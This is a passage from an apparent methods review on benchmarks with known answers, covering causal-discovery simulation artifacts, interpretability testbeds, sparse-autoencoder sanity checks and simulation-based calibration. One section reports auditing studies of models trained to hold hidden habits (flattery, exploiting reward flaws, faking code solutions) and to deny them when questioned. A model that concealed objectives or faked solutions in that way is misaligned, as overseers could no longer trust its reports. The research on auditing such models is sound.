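Researchers can remove the clue by standardizing the data, which means rescaling every variable to a variance of 1. Reisach and colleagues found that NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise did far worse on standardized data, but a version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise did better. Sortnregress did no better on standardized data than the same regression with the variables in random order.

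A simpler test used generated chains of ten variables, and the only task was to identify which end was the beginning. One rule used variances, and the other chose the direction in which the regression coefficients between neighboring variables tended to grow.

| Data | Correct using variances | Correct using coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 99.4% | 93.7% |
| Standardized | 50.0% | 97.0% |
| Weights rescaled before simulation | 79.3% | 69.1% |

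After standardization, the variance rule did no better than guessing, but the coefficient rule became slightly more accurate. The simulated data therefore contained a second clue that rescaling could not remove.

Other researchers have since found the variance clue in time-series benchmarks. In *Composable Causality* (2026), sorting by variance had an F1 score of 0.93, against 0.99 for DYNOTEARS, a time-series relative of NOTEARS. The clue had no effect on three methods that ignore the scale of the data, so it can change how methods rank as well as raise their scores.

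### The clue that survives standardizing

If every weight in a chain is 1 and every noise term has variance 1, the variances along the chain are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Each new variable gets the same amount of noise, but this noise is a shrinking share of its total variance. The correlation between neighbors therefore rises, from 0.71 for the first pair to 0.82 for the second and 0.87 for the third, and standardizing the variables doesn't change these correlations.

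*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023) measures this pattern with $R^2$, the share of a variable's variance that all the other variables together can predict. In a ten-variable chain of the kind just described, $R^2$ is 0.50 for the first variable, 0.75 for the second and 0.94 for the ninth. It falls to 0.90 for the tenth, which has no later variable to help predict it. *R²-sortability* is defined like varsortability but with $R^2$ in place of variance.

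A version of sortnregress that sorts by $R^2$ again rivaled established methods, this time on standardized data. When $R^2$-sortability was close to 1, this version beat the PC algorithm, which tests for statistical independence, and did at least as well as FGES, which searches for the best-scoring graph.

It is less clear whether real data contain these clues. The 2021 and 2023 papers both examined a well-known dataset on signaling between proteins, with 853 observations of 11 variables. Its varsortability was close to chance, at 0.57 in the first paper and 0.65 in the second, but its R²-sortability was 0.82. No method predicted interventions well. PC made wrong predictions for an average of 43.7 pairs of variables, compared with 48.1 for sorting by R², 52.6 for a random order and 53 for a graph with no arrows.

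### Data generators designed to remove the clues

In *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) changed the simulation to standardize each variable before using it to compute the next. With all weights at 1, every pair of neighbors in a chain then has the same correlation, 0.71. On the sparse random graphs they tested, $R^2$-sortability was close to 0.5, and sorting by $R^2$ lost its advantage.

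Ormaniec and colleagues also found that NOTEARS did better on the new data than on data standardized afterwards, although neither contained the variance clue. Standardizing a chain afterwards leaves very little noise in its later variables, and NOTEARS works best when all variables have equal noise. To separate the effect of the noise from that of the missing clue, they simulated data that kept the clue but had the noise levels of each type of standardized data. NOTEARS did better with the noise levels from the new generator. Standardizing therefore probably caused part of the method's collapse in 2021 by distorting the noise, not by removing the clue.

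Removing a clue can also create the opposite one. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (Herman, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) compared four earlier data generators designed to fix the problem. In data from one of them, DAG Onion, variance tended to fall along the causal order, so an algorithm could have guessed the order by sorting the variables from high variance to low. NOTEARS, which had been far ahead of most rivals on standard data, scored much lower on data from all four generators.

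Herman and colleagues argue that a realistic simulation should not link variance to causal order, because the researcher chooses how many earlier causes to include in the graph. If she drops $x$ from the chain $x \to y \to z$, $y$ becomes the first variable, but its variance stays the same. They do expect $R^2$ to tend to fall slightly along the causal order. When one cause has several effects, their separate noise partly cancels out, so together they can predict the cause well. Nothing in the graph can predict the noise in a variable that has no effects. Their generator keeps this pattern because they consider it natural.

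In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) conjecture that no generator can be neutral, because every restriction on the simulated data favors some methods. They compared DirectLiNGAM, which can identify every arrow when the noise is not normally distributed, with FLOP, which identifies only the Markov equivalence class. On random graphs with 50 variables, the data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions, but FLOP still did better, even when the arrows it left undirected were given random directions. These graphs had small equivalence classes, so few directions had to be guessed. On simple chains, where each equivalence class contained 50 graphs, DirectLiNGAM did better.

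### Tests on real interventions

Experiments can provide evidence about causes without a simulation. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) uses two datasets in which biologists suppressed individual genes and measured the activity of other genes in single cells. Each contains about 163,000 cells. The experiments targeted 622 genes in one cell line, K562, and 383 in the other, RPE1.

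Nobody knows the full network of causes among these genes, so the benchmark checks each predicted effect against the experiments. If an algorithm predicts that gene A affects gene B, the benchmark measures how much suppressing A changes the activity of B. It also estimates how many real effects the algorithm missed.

Algorithms usually do better on synthetic data when they can use the results of interventions, but they did not here. GES, which uses only observations, ranked fifth of 12 methods on K562 and eleventh on RPE1. GIES, which extends GES to also use interventions, ranked seventh and twelfth. Sortnregress, the deliberately simple method, ranked third on K562 and first on RPE1.

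So variance may be a useful clue in real gene data. That would be a problem for *Simulation-based Benchmarking for Causal Structure Learning in Gene Perturbation Experiments* (2024), which presents a gene simulator and lists low varsortability as a requirement. But the scoring may also have favored sortnregress. The measured change in a gene's activity depends on its scale, so arrows pointing to highly variable genes may score well, and sorting by variance produces many such arrows. Most of the other methods also had to analyze the genes in smaller groups because they could not handle all of them at once.

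Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built two machines whose physics they understand: a wind tunnel with fans and pressure sensors, and a light tunnel with adjustable lamps and polarizing filters. A computer can change one setting at a time, so they could check each machine's causal graph with randomized experiments. In the light tunnel, GES and UT-IGSP, which uses interventions, found the strong linear effects of the main lamp on the sensors. Both methods did worse on the effects of weaker lamps and the nonlinear effects of the filters. In the wind tunnel, the time-series method PCMCI+ did about as well as random guessing, although it was designed for this kind of data.

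These tests contradict the expectation that interventions would help and show that methods can fail on simple physical systems. They are weaker evidence about whether rankings from synthetic data generally hold on real data. Testing this would require running the same methods on real data and on simulations matched to it, and neither project reports such a comparison.

### The dispute over synthetic experiments

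In *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019) argue that researchers should more often test algorithms on empirical data and score the algorithms' predictions about interventions. They report that this gives substantially different results from comparing graphs on synthetic data. Chevalley and colleagues add that simulated data tend to fit the assumptions of the method under test, and that those who design the simulations have many settings to choose from.

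Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Position*, arguing that synthetic experiments are necessary for understanding precisely what causal machine learning methods can do. They propose principles for making these experiments more rigorous.

An experiment by Kugler and colleagues supports the case for simulation. They gradually changed the noise toward a normal distribution and found that DirectLiNGAM failed when the noise was close to normal, while FLOP was unaffected. Nobody could adjust the noise in living cells this way, so real data would not have isolated the cause of the failure. For example, every method did badly on the protein data, but those results did not explain why.

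However, a simulation can test only the problems that its designers thought to include. Researchers had used the standard simulations for years before anyone measured varsortability, and CausalBench's results on interventions were a surprise. Simulation is better for explaining failures, but a high score on simulated data is weak evidence of success on other data, particularly if nobody has run a trivial baseline.

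### A trivial baseline for planted principles

In a preference test, the planted principle may also be the largest or most frequent difference between the responses. If each pair has one story about cats and one about dogs, a method could identify this difference without learning much from the labels. The experimenter should therefore run a baseline that is given the response pairs without their labels and lists their most frequent differences.

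In the earlier design, sources and bold type each differed in 600 of the 1,000 discovery pairs, greetings in 500 and tables in 200. If the baseline may name three traits, it chooses sources, bold type and greetings. Bold type was the decoy, so the baseline finds two of the three real traits, a recall of 67% if direction is ignored.

Ranking the principles by net votes selects the same three traits. That ranking uses all 1,000 labels, but here they determine only the direction of each preference. The baseline shows that the ranking's 67% recall of the planted traits, which might otherwise look respectable, is no better than that of a method that ignored the labels.

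The baseline also needs a way to choose directions. One version can choose them at random, and comparing a method with it tests whether the method learned anything from the labels. A stronger version can choose the side of each difference that won more often. If a complicated method can't beat the stronger version, the test gives no reason to prefer the method.

The baseline would probably do well on the orthogonal dataset from Findeis and colleagues, where every pair contrasts two pets, two colors or two flavors. Their closest control drew principles at random from the candidates, which sharply lowered agreement with the labels. But a random draw is weaker than a baseline that picks the most common differences, so this result doesn't show how well the baseline would do.

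The baseline would take almost no extra work for Movva and colleagues' method. Their autoencoder learns its features without labels, so a researcher could rank the features by how often they are active and compare that ranking with the one by effect on the win rate.

Giving the same pairs several sets of labels, as described earlier, keeps the baseline from scoring well. If the experimenter makes four sets, one for each of the four traits, a baseline that ignores the labels and always names the same trait can be right for only one set.

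If she made the planted principle the rarest difference, a method could succeed by naming rare differences. The generator that reversed the variance clue made the same mistake. Choosing the planted traits at random, regardless of how often they differ, avoids both problems.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In a simulated causal graph, the causal relationships themselves create the clue, because $y$ varies more when $x$ affects it. Labeling finished responses doesn't change how they differ, so when an experimenter relabels existing pairs, the frequency of each trait reveals the planted principle only if she tends to choose common traits as principles. Writing new pairs is more like simulating a causal graph, because the principle shapes the text and may leave other cues in it.

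Frequency is also more meaningful than variance. Switching from centimeters to millimeters changes a variable's variance, but no change of units affects how many pairs differ in their sources. The experimenter therefore can't remove differences in frequency by standardizing. She would have to add or remove pairs, which changes how many labels each principle affects. And if sources are the most common difference and the labelers care about them, a method is right to report sources. A tie with the baseline then means that the test was too easy, not that the method failed.

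Causal discovery must also work out which way each arrow points. In preference data the responses always come before the label, so the remaining problem is to decide which differences between the responses influenced the choice. With an artificial labeler, the experimenter can edit a response and run the labeler again, which is far easier than suppressing genes in thousands of cells. With existing human labels, she can't ask the same people again, but she can flip selected labels and see how a reward model changes.

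## What interpretability benchmarks with known answers show

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks produce their outputs. They can change any number inside a network and run it again, but they rarely know the right explanation of its outputs, because nobody designed the computation it learned. To test their methods, they have built networks, functions and behaviors that they can already explain. Several of these tests concern sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues use to find features in preference data.

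### Networks that run a known algorithm

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, so researchers know exactly which algorithm the network runs. But compiled networks differ from trained ones, and according to the paper, nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes some of the differences between compiled and trained networks. Most weights in a compiled network are zero, and its features don't overlap. Trained networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. A method tuned on compiled networks might work only because so many of their weights are zero.

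Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to run the same algorithms. They assigned each step of an algorithm to a part of the network. During training, they ran the network on one input but replaced one part's activity with its activity on another input. The network then had to produce the output the algorithm would give if the result of the matching step were swapped in the same way.

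An earlier version of this training tested only the parts of the network that were assigned a step in the planned algorithm, so other parts could contribute to the output undetected. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network for computing 3x + 2 that always gives the right answer, although parts outside the algorithm still affect its output. Their stricter version also swaps the activity of those parts and penalizes any change in the output.

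The collection contains 86 networks. In the 16 that Gupta and colleagues studied most closely, the unassigned parts had little effect. One method for finding algorithms also behaved more like it does on ordinarily trained networks when tested on these networks than when tested on compiled ones.

With these networks, the researchers could rank methods that earlier tests had not separated. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004) than subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients. But the new networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because of the strict training, so the way the researchers built in the known answer may have hurt some methods. Small gradients can't fully explain the difference, since another gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC.

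An experimenter who uses a language model as the labeler can use the stricter check. Suppose she plants a preference for responses that cite sources. She can add or remove a greeting in one response and ask for the label again. If the labels change more often than when she repeats the question with no edit, the labeler is also using a principle she didn't plant.

The rankings are weak evidence about preference-explanation methods, because each InterpBench network is tiny and runs one algorithm, and the ranked methods return a list of the network's parts rather than a description in words.

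### Functions that a model must put into words

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is the benchmark closest to recovering principles. It contains more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions. One function returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. Another scores how closely a word is related to road transport. A language model, the interpreter, describes each function based on some of its inputs and outputs.

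Another language model, Vicuna-13B, computes the scores for the concept functions, so Schwettmann and colleagues checked its scores against words that people had linked to each concept. Those words scored 0.85 on average, and words linked to other concepts scored 0.08.

An evaluator model grades a description by picking which of three examples fits it. Only one example comes from the true function, so guessing gives 33%. Schwettmann and colleagues found this method more sensitive to small differences, such as "transportation" instead of "road transportation", than asking a model to compare two descriptions. The table shows the scores when the interpreter chose its own inputs, when it saw ten fixed examples, and when it started with those examples and could then try more.

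| Interpreter and type of function | Own inputs | Fixed examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concepts | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| GPT-4, factual relations | 78% | 74% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5, concepts | 39% | 81% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5, factual relations | 37% | 64% | 68% |

The best interpreter that chose its own inputs failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. These models are now far out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones would perform. The benefit of examples is more likely to last, because it comes from the difficulty of finding relevant inputs. The interpreters tended to start with words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a concept such as arachnids. Only two of the ten fixed examples fitted the concept, but the set still raised GPT-4's score by 33 points.

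A preference method usually works from fixed pairs, with no guarantee that two of every ten will be relevant. If a planted principle applies to 5% of pairs, a discoverer that reads ten random pairs has a 60% chance of seeing none where it applies. If it then failed to propose the principle, the cause would be the sample, not the model's ability to describe what it sees.

A description's score also depends on the wrong examples used in the test. For functions that edit text, GPT-4's code reproduced the true outputs exactly for only 23% of functions, but its descriptions scored 82% on the three-way choice. The wrong examples came from other functions, so a vague description was often enough to rule them out. An experimenter who grades descriptions of a principle about sources this way should include wrong examples that fit a close rival, such as a preference for longer answers.

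FIND's interpreters also tended to miss exceptions, such as the South American countries above. An experimenter could plant a preference with a similar exception, for example favoring short answers except when the user wants a story, and include stories among the test pairs.

In other ways FIND is easier than preference data, because the interpreter can query a function again and each answer concerns a single input. A preference label compares two long texts that may differ in dozens of ways, and the labeler is usually no longer available for further questions.

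### Models with planted habits

Other researchers train a language model to have a hidden habit and ask auditors to find it. In a 2025 test by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. Such tests are hard to repeat because auditors who know the answer can't take part again.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 habits, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests or faking solutions to programming problems. They instilled each habit with either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

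The auditor questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. In the three most successful setups, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor.

| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Helper's prompts that make the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Helper's prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
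| Helper's prompts that fix the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped with one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, raising the success rate from one run in 16 to eight in 16. In another case, they surfaced features about the format of programming contests, but the auditor asked general coding questions and never found the faked solutions. Similarly, a preference method's discoverer may miss a planted principle or a later step may discard it, so an experimenter testing the method should record whether the principle appeared among the candidates.

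The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the habit. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents with weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with stronger training against it. Having the model continue plain text succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the first group, probably because those models had learned their habits from plain text. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

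A preference-explanation method could likewise do well because it suits one way of making the data. Testing it on two kinds of data would show whether it succeeds on pairs that a language model wrote to show a principle but fails on existing responses relabeled to follow the same principle.

The scoring also rewards guessing, because an auditor can make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. Flattery is a common fault in chatbots, so an auditor might name it without evidence. Running the same auditor on the original Llama model would show how often ten guesses include each habit by luck.

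### Why planted habits can be too easy to find

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a more general problem. They studied 33 models finetuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. They had finetuned 20 of these themselves, and other researchers had finetuned the rest. They ran each model and its original version on the same random web text and subtracted one's internal activity from the other's.

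The difference revealed the training material even though the web text was unrelated to it. When Minder and colleagues translated the difference into words, the result for the cake model included terms such as "Culinary". When they added the difference to the model's activity while it answered unrelated questions, the model wrote about baking.

An agent based on GPT-5 then received these results and could also send five prompts to each model. It identified the broad training objective for 91% of the models. The best agent without the results identified it for 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts.

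Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. The training texts all shared a subject, so a model could predict them better by always favoring that subject. Removing this bias made the models worse at predicting their training texts, but it made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text.

Broad training to make a model a good chatbot left few or no traces, so a method that relies on traces to find planted habits may not find habits that arise naturally. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data largely removed the traces. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average score exceeded the grade for identifying the broad subject. But in some models, the mixing also weakened the facts the researchers were trying to plant.

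Sheshadri and colleagues mixed their demonstrations with an equal number of ordinary conversations, which may be one reason the resulting models were harder to audit. They also warn that narrow training may make their models easier to audit than models whose unwanted behaviors emerge more diffusely.

Planted preference data can be too uniform in the same way, particularly if one principle determines every label. An experimenter can make the data less uniform by mixing in ordinary human-labeled pairs. Suppose the principle applies to every pair and matches 90% of the planted labels, but matches the ordinary labels only by chance, or half the time. It then matches 70% of all labels when the two sets are the same size, and 63% when there are twice as many ordinary pairs as planted ones.

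Mixing planted pairs with ordinary ones makes false discoveries harder to count, because a principle the experimenter didn't plant may describe a real preference in the ordinary pairs. She can run the method on the ordinary pairs alone, then add the planted pairs and see what changes.

Subtracting activity has no direct counterpart in preference data, because there is no earlier version of the labelers to compare with. A developer could compare a reward model with the model it started from, but this would explain what the reward model learned, which may differ from what the labelers wanted.

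### Explanations that ignored the model

Methods can also fail by returning a plausible explanation that doesn't depend on what they are supposed to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this for methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network.

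Another test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized the labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape explained the label. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed both tests.

Later work questioned the first test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results depend on how researchers randomize the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results also depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a map that highlights it may look right for almost any network. The paper used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object and passed the test.

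The same objection applies to tests that shuffle the preference labels. If every pair contrasts a cat story with a dog story, a method may give similar-looking answers with real and shuffled labels, even if it uses the labels to choose between cats and dogs. The test is fairer when the stories in each pair differ in several ways.

Shuffling labels also can't test the features that Movva and colleagues use, because those don't depend on the labels. Testing them requires other controls.

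### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

Movva and colleagues apply sparse autoencoders to embeddings of responses, while interpretability researchers apply them to a language model's internal activity. Both groups describe the features and test the descriptions in much the same way.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well as those for trained models. A control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared scored close to chance.

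Features in random models tended to respond to one or a few particular words at every layer, while those in trained models became less tied to single words in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders may have accurately described something simple, since even a random network preserves some of the structure of the text it receives. If so, the descriptions were right, but a high score did not show that the model had learned anything.

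*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, found that autoencoders did significantly better on a trained model than on a random one in most tests that use labeled concepts. One test, targeted probe perturbation, gave the opposite result, but later work found that test unreliable.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. They let training move each feature's direction only slightly from a random starting point. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to a model's answers.

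This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the restricted features could still learn a lot. Their directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature orthogonal to its starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, whereas two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

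When Korznikov and colleagues kept the directions completely fixed at random values, one type of autoencoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 for targeted changes, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after full training. That test can therefore distinguish learned directions from random ones. The concept detection test could not distinguish them in at least one setting, where both kinds scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders.

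### Sparse autoencoders and known features

Researchers can test recovery directly by building artificial activity from features they chose. Korznikov and colleagues combined 3,200 features, some common and others very rare, in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

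When every feature was equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while a BatchTopK autoencoder recovered three. Both had the right number of features and the right average number active at a time. The failure to recover features therefore depends on the autoencoder's design as well as on the data.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic artificial data. Some of its 16,384 features tend to occur together, and others can occur only when a broader feature does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The paper measures how well the autoencoder's features indicate when the true ones are active. The best type of autoencoder reached an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained with the right answers. The type that recovered the true features best was poor at rebuilding the data, while the most accurate type at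 rebuilding it recovered features poorly.

More recent results are no better. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on data in which some features occur only alongside others. The autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all the features. Their closest matches to the true features typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, below the required 0.95. The runs covered only ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings.

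These percentages depend on the artificial data and on the definition of a match. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the same autoencoder can score best at different settings depending on whether features are matched by direction or by when they are active.

Known features can also show whether the usual tests are reliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, built a perfect autoencoder directly from the true features and scored it alongside 35 trained ones. The spurious correlation removal test ranked it below 11 of the trained ones. In one of its settings, targeted probe perturbation, the test that had favored random networks, gave lower scores as training continued. Concept detection tracked true quality much better, but it scored nearly every autoencoder above 99% on the simplest tasks, so it could hardly separate good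 ones from mediocre ones.

An experimenter can run the same check on a score for constitutions by scoring the planted constitution alongside several damaged copies, for example with a principle removed or reversed. If a damaged copy often scores higher than the planted constitution, she should not use that score to compare methods.

### Testing the features behind a preference method

The recovery rates above don't apply directly to preference data. Korznikov and colleagues looked for 3,200 features in vectors of 100 numbers. Movva and colleagues looked for 32 in vectors of 1,536 numbers, and they wanted recurring differences between responses, not every feature a model uses.

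Having only 32 features creates a different risk, because responses can differ in far more ways than that. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain that an autoencoder with too few features can reconstruct its data better by merging several true features into one. This is particularly harmful when the merged traits affect the labels differently.

In the design described earlier, one response had both the source and the bold type in 480 pairs, while in 120 pairs one response had the source and the other had the bold type. Suppose the autoencoder learns a single feature that is the average of the two differences. Its value is 1 or −1 in the 480 pairs and zero in the 120, where the differences cancel out. Those 120 pairs contain all the evidence that labelers want sources and don't care about bold type, so the regression can't use that evidence, however many labels it has.

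An experimenter can detect this before making any labels by comparing each feature with the traits she added to the responses. If every feature that follows sources also follows bold type, she can train the autoencoder with more features or add pairs in which the two traits conflict. She should also include a rare trait, since the autoencoders in the tests above mostly missed rare features.

Random directions would be a useful baseline. The experimenter would describe them, test the descriptions and run the regression, as with the learned features. Movva and colleagues' comparison with principal component analysis is good evidence that the sparse features are easier to describe, but it doesn't show how many descriptions would pass the test if the features were random.

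A researcher could also use an embedding model with random weights, as Heap and colleagues did with language models. Features for emojis or bold type might still do well, because they depend on particular symbols. This would not discredit them, since people may in fact prefer bold type. But if a feature described as "frankness" did equally well with random weights, it would probably be responding to a few words rather than to frankness.

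Some uses of the method don't require it to find the true features. When Movva and colleagues reversed labels to make a reward model safer, their refusal feature only had to identify the pairs whose labels should be reversed.

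## Simulation-based calibration of stated confidence

Some preference methods also report the uncertainty in their estimates. From the same 30 labels, one program might report that the response with a source wins between 55% and 81% of the time, and another might report between 59% and 79%. The narrower range is more useful if it is correct, but it could be the result of a programming mistake. Simulation-based calibration (SBC), a test from Bayesian statistics, can detect such mistakes by running a program on many simulated datasets with known answers.

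### Priors, posteriors and calibration

Bayesian statistics expresses uncertainty about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution. The *prior* describes what a researcher considers plausible before she sees the data, and the *posterior* describes what is plausible afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown quantity, $y$ is the data and $p(\theta)$ is the prior. The likelihood $p(y \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the data if $\theta$ were the true value.

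Suppose a principle applies to 30 pairs, and $\theta$ is the chance that the response satisfying it wins. If every value from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible beforehand, the prior is uniform. If that response wins $k$ of the 30 pairs, the posterior is a Beta distribution:

$$\theta \mid k \sim \text{Beta}(k+1,\; 31-k).$$

With 21 wins, this is Beta(22, 10), which has a mean of 69% and puts 90% of its probability between 55% and 81%.

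A method is *calibrated* if events happen as often as its stated probabilities predict. For example, its 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. An experimenter can check this on labels she generated herself, because she knows the true values.

A single planted value is not enough for the check. If the labeler has no preference, $\theta$ is 50%, but the response satisfying the principle might still win 21 of the 30 pairs by chance. The correct interval, 55% to 81%, would then miss the true value. A faulty program that divides both counts by three would use 7 wins out of 10 and report an interval of 44% to 86%, which contains the true value, so the program would seem to have succeeded. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point with a different example. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020)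 adds that correct Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior, not for each true value separately.

### The rank of the true value

SBC therefore draws many true values from the prior. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw a true value of $\theta$ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset using that value.
3. Give the dataset to the program and take $L$ random draws from the posterior it computes.
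4. Count how many of the draws are below the true value. This count is the true value's rank, a whole number from 0 to $L$.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the program is correct, every rank from 0 to $L$ is equally likely, so the histogram should be flat apart from random variation.

If we simulated millions of datasets and kept only those with exactly 21 wins, the true values behind them would, by definition, follow the correct posterior, Beta(22, 10). A correct program's draws follow the same distribution. The true value and the $L$ draws are then $L+1$ independent values from one distribution, so the true value is equally likely to be in any of the $L+1$ positions when they are sorted. *Diffusing the assumptions* (2026), a paper on data analysis for the gravitational-wave detector LISA, uses this form of the argument.

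Talts and colleagues prove the result with an integral. Let $u$ be the share of the posterior that lies below the true value. By the argument above, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Each draw has probability $u$ of falling below the true value, so the probability of rank $r$ is

$$P(r) = \int_0^1 \binom{L}{r} u^r (1-u)^{L-r}\, du = \frac{1}{L+1}.$$

The idea is older than the use of ranks. Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006) proved in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles* that the share of draws below the true value becomes uniformly distributed as the number of draws grows. With finitely many draws, the share can take only $L+1$ values, including exactly 0 and 1, which their statistical test cannot handle. Talts and colleagues ran the older procedure on a correct linear regression, and it wrongly indicated serious problems. Ranks avoid this problem because their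 distribution is exact for any number of draws.

Users care about whether a 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time. *Simulation-Based Calibration*, a guide for users of the statistical software Stan, explains that uniform ranks also guarantee this, and that the same holds for intervals at every other level.

### Thirty pairs, counted twice

Suppose a program reads every pair twice, perhaps because the file lists each one in both orders. If the true count is 21 wins out of 30, the program computes its posterior from 42 wins out of 60. The estimate hardly changes, but the 90% interval shrinks to between 59% and 79%, and nothing in the output looks wrong.

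An experimenter runs SBC with 1,000 simulated datasets and 99 posterior draws per dataset. This gives 100 possible ranks, which she sorts into ten groups of ten. The table shows roughly how many of the 1,000 ranks she should expect in each group.

| Ranks | Correct program | Pairs counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 and 90–99 | 100 each | 180 each |
| 10–19 and 80–89 | 100 each | 95 each |
| 20–29 and 70–79 | 100 each | 80 each |
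| 30–39 and 60–69 | 100 each | 75 each |
| 40–49 and 50–59 | 100 each | 70 each |

The faulty program produces a U-shaped histogram. Its posteriors are too narrow, so the true value too often falls below or above nearly all the draws. Its 90% intervals contain the true value only about 76% of the time.

The difference is easy to see, because a correct program would put between about 76 and 125 ranks in a given group 99% of the time. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations per histogram bar, or 200 for ten bars. Even with only 200 simulations, we would expect about 36 ranks in each end group instead of 20.

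### Reading other shapes

The shape of the histogram can indicate what kind of mistake the program makes.

| Histogram | Usual meaning | Example with 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | No error detected | The correct Beta posterior |
| U-shaped | Posteriors too narrow | Pairs counted twice |
| Hump in the middle | Posteriors too wide | Both counts divided by three |
| Too many low ranks | Estimates too high | Pairs where the principle doesn't apply added as wins |
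| Too many high ranks | Estimates too low | The same pairs added as losses |

The second and third shapes are easy to confuse, and *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) describes them the wrong way round. If the posterior is far too wide, the true value will usually fall near the middle of the draws, which produces the hump.

A U shape can have other causes. Talts and colleagues simulated regression slopes from a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 but fitted a model whose prior had a standard deviation of 1. The ranks were U-shaped because the priors didn't match, even though the computation was exact. Correlated draws also produce spikes at the ends. Many Bayesian programs generate each draw from the previous one, so consecutive draws are similar, and researchers should keep only draws that are far enough apart to be nearly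 independent.

Small errors may not show in a histogram of the ranks. Talts and colleagues tested a fast approximation on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, using 1,000 simulations. Every bar was within its expected range, but a plot of the cumulative distribution showed slightly too many low ranks.

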